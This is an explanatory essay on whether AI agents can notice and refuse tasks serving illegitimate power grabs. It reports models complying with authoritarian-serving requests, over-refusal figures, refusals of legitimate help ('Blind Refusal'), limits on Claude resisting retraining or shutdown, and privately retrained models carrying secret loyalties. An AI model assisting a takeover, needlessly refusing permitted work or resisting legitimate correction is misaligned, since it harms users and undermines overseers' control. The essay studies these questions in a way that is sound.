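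*Living constitutions* (2026) lists illegitimate seizures of power among the few things that Claude must never assist. But Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, explained in a March 2026 talk that its absolute prohibitions apply only to flagrant cases. Editing an approval list is not flagrant, so Claude would have to weigh a faint suspicion against all the ordinary reasons for doing the task.

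### What a model can see

The evidence so far suggests that models are poor at noticing what their work is for. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. At the hardest level, the request was for a harmless-looking change to software that plainly served an authoritarian project, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

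Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. Newer models may do better, but the clues were in the code the models were editing, and an agent in a compartmentalized plan might have no such clues.

*PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models and found slightly more reason for hope. The models more often refused requests to grab power than requests that only strengthened the user's own position. They also refused more often when the request came from another AI agent, so a lead agent might find it harder than a person would to assign the tasks in a plot. These refusals help only if the task looks like a power grab. The models also judged requests unevenly, as they were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others.

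An agent that refused whenever it saw a warning sign would usually be wrong to refuse. Suppose a company's agents handle a million sensitive tasks a year, 100 of which serve a plot, and they see warning signs in 80 percent of those 100 and 1 percent of the rest, as before. The agents would correctly refuse 80 tasks and wrongly refuse almost 10,000. If they instead sent these tasks to the independent reviewers, the reviewers would receive about 40 each working day. Five people could probably manage that, and a false alarm would cause a short delay instead of a refusal.

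Hall also mentions a political objection. A request to streamline content moderation could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and a private company that trains its models to refuse such requests may be overruling an elected government.

Models can also refuse the wrong people. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that refuse to help users get around unjust or illegitimate rules. In one example, a user leaves water in the desert for refugees, which a new law has made a crime, and asks how to disable a truck's tracking device. GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refuses. There are ordinary reasons not to help someone defeat a tracker, but after a successful coup, a model that defers to any rule might obey the new regime's decrees and refuse to help people resist them. A designer of law-following AI therefore has to decide whose law the model should follow, since a court might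 hold, as in *Dosso*, that a successful revolution creates its own law.

### Who can change the model's instructions?

The executive in the running example controls the company that trains the model. Carlsmith says Anthropic wrote the passage on power partly to constrain itself. But Claude may only object and withhold its work. It must not resist legitimate decisions by Anthropic to retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic wants to keep the ability to do this in case Claude's values turn out to be wrong, but an executive whom Claude refused might use the same ability to train a more obedient model.

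Anthropic can also amend the constitution easily. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult because the document will need many corrections. Outsiders can notice changes to the published text, but they cannot see a model that a leader has altered privately, and Hall admits that no test of the public version would detect one.

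Abiri points out that Anthropic told *TIME* it would not necessarily train the models it supplies to the U.S. military on the constitution, so the comparison with a soldier may not apply to the models that soldiers use. Companies also have trouble monitoring how governments use their models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

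A company could treat changes to a model's values as sensitive tasks that require a written purpose, several approvers and an outside audit for secret loyalties. As long as people do the retraining, the executive needs their help, and they would see more of the plan than the engineer who edits the approval list. An order to remove a model's objections to illegitimate power is much harder to mistake for maintenance than an edit to that list. It could still have an innocent explanation, since companies sometimes build research models without the usual refusals. If AI systems did the retraining, there might be no human helper to question the order.

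### Asking an AI what the task might be for

AI can also help the people who remain. The engineer could describe the access change to a model and ask what purposes it might serve and how to tell maintenance from something worse. This takes a minute and does not annoy the executive. The model might suggest a check the engineer had not thought of, such as whether the security team approved the new list.

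The model would have only the information the engineer gave it. It could list a takeover among the possible purposes, but a single sign would not be enough to show that one was likely. Employees would also need a safe way to ask. Describing a restricted project to an outside company's model may break the employer's rules, and the executive might be able to read questions put to the company's own model. A system whose logs went only to the independent reviewers would avoid both problems, and would let the reviewers notice when the engineer, the lawyer and the manager had asked similar questions.

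People may not ask questions even when asking is easy, as the experiments on willful ignorance showed. If they do ask, the conversation creates evidence. If the engineer typed that a plot seemed highly probable and then made the change, a prosecutor could use the log to prove the belief requirement. Having asked would count against a finding that the engineer avoided the truth, but perhaps not by much. In *Musselman*, the Seventh Circuit refused to protect a defendant whose enquiries were never going to produce real answers. Similarly, an engineer who gave the model only the executive's cover story could expect to be told that it sounded reasonable.
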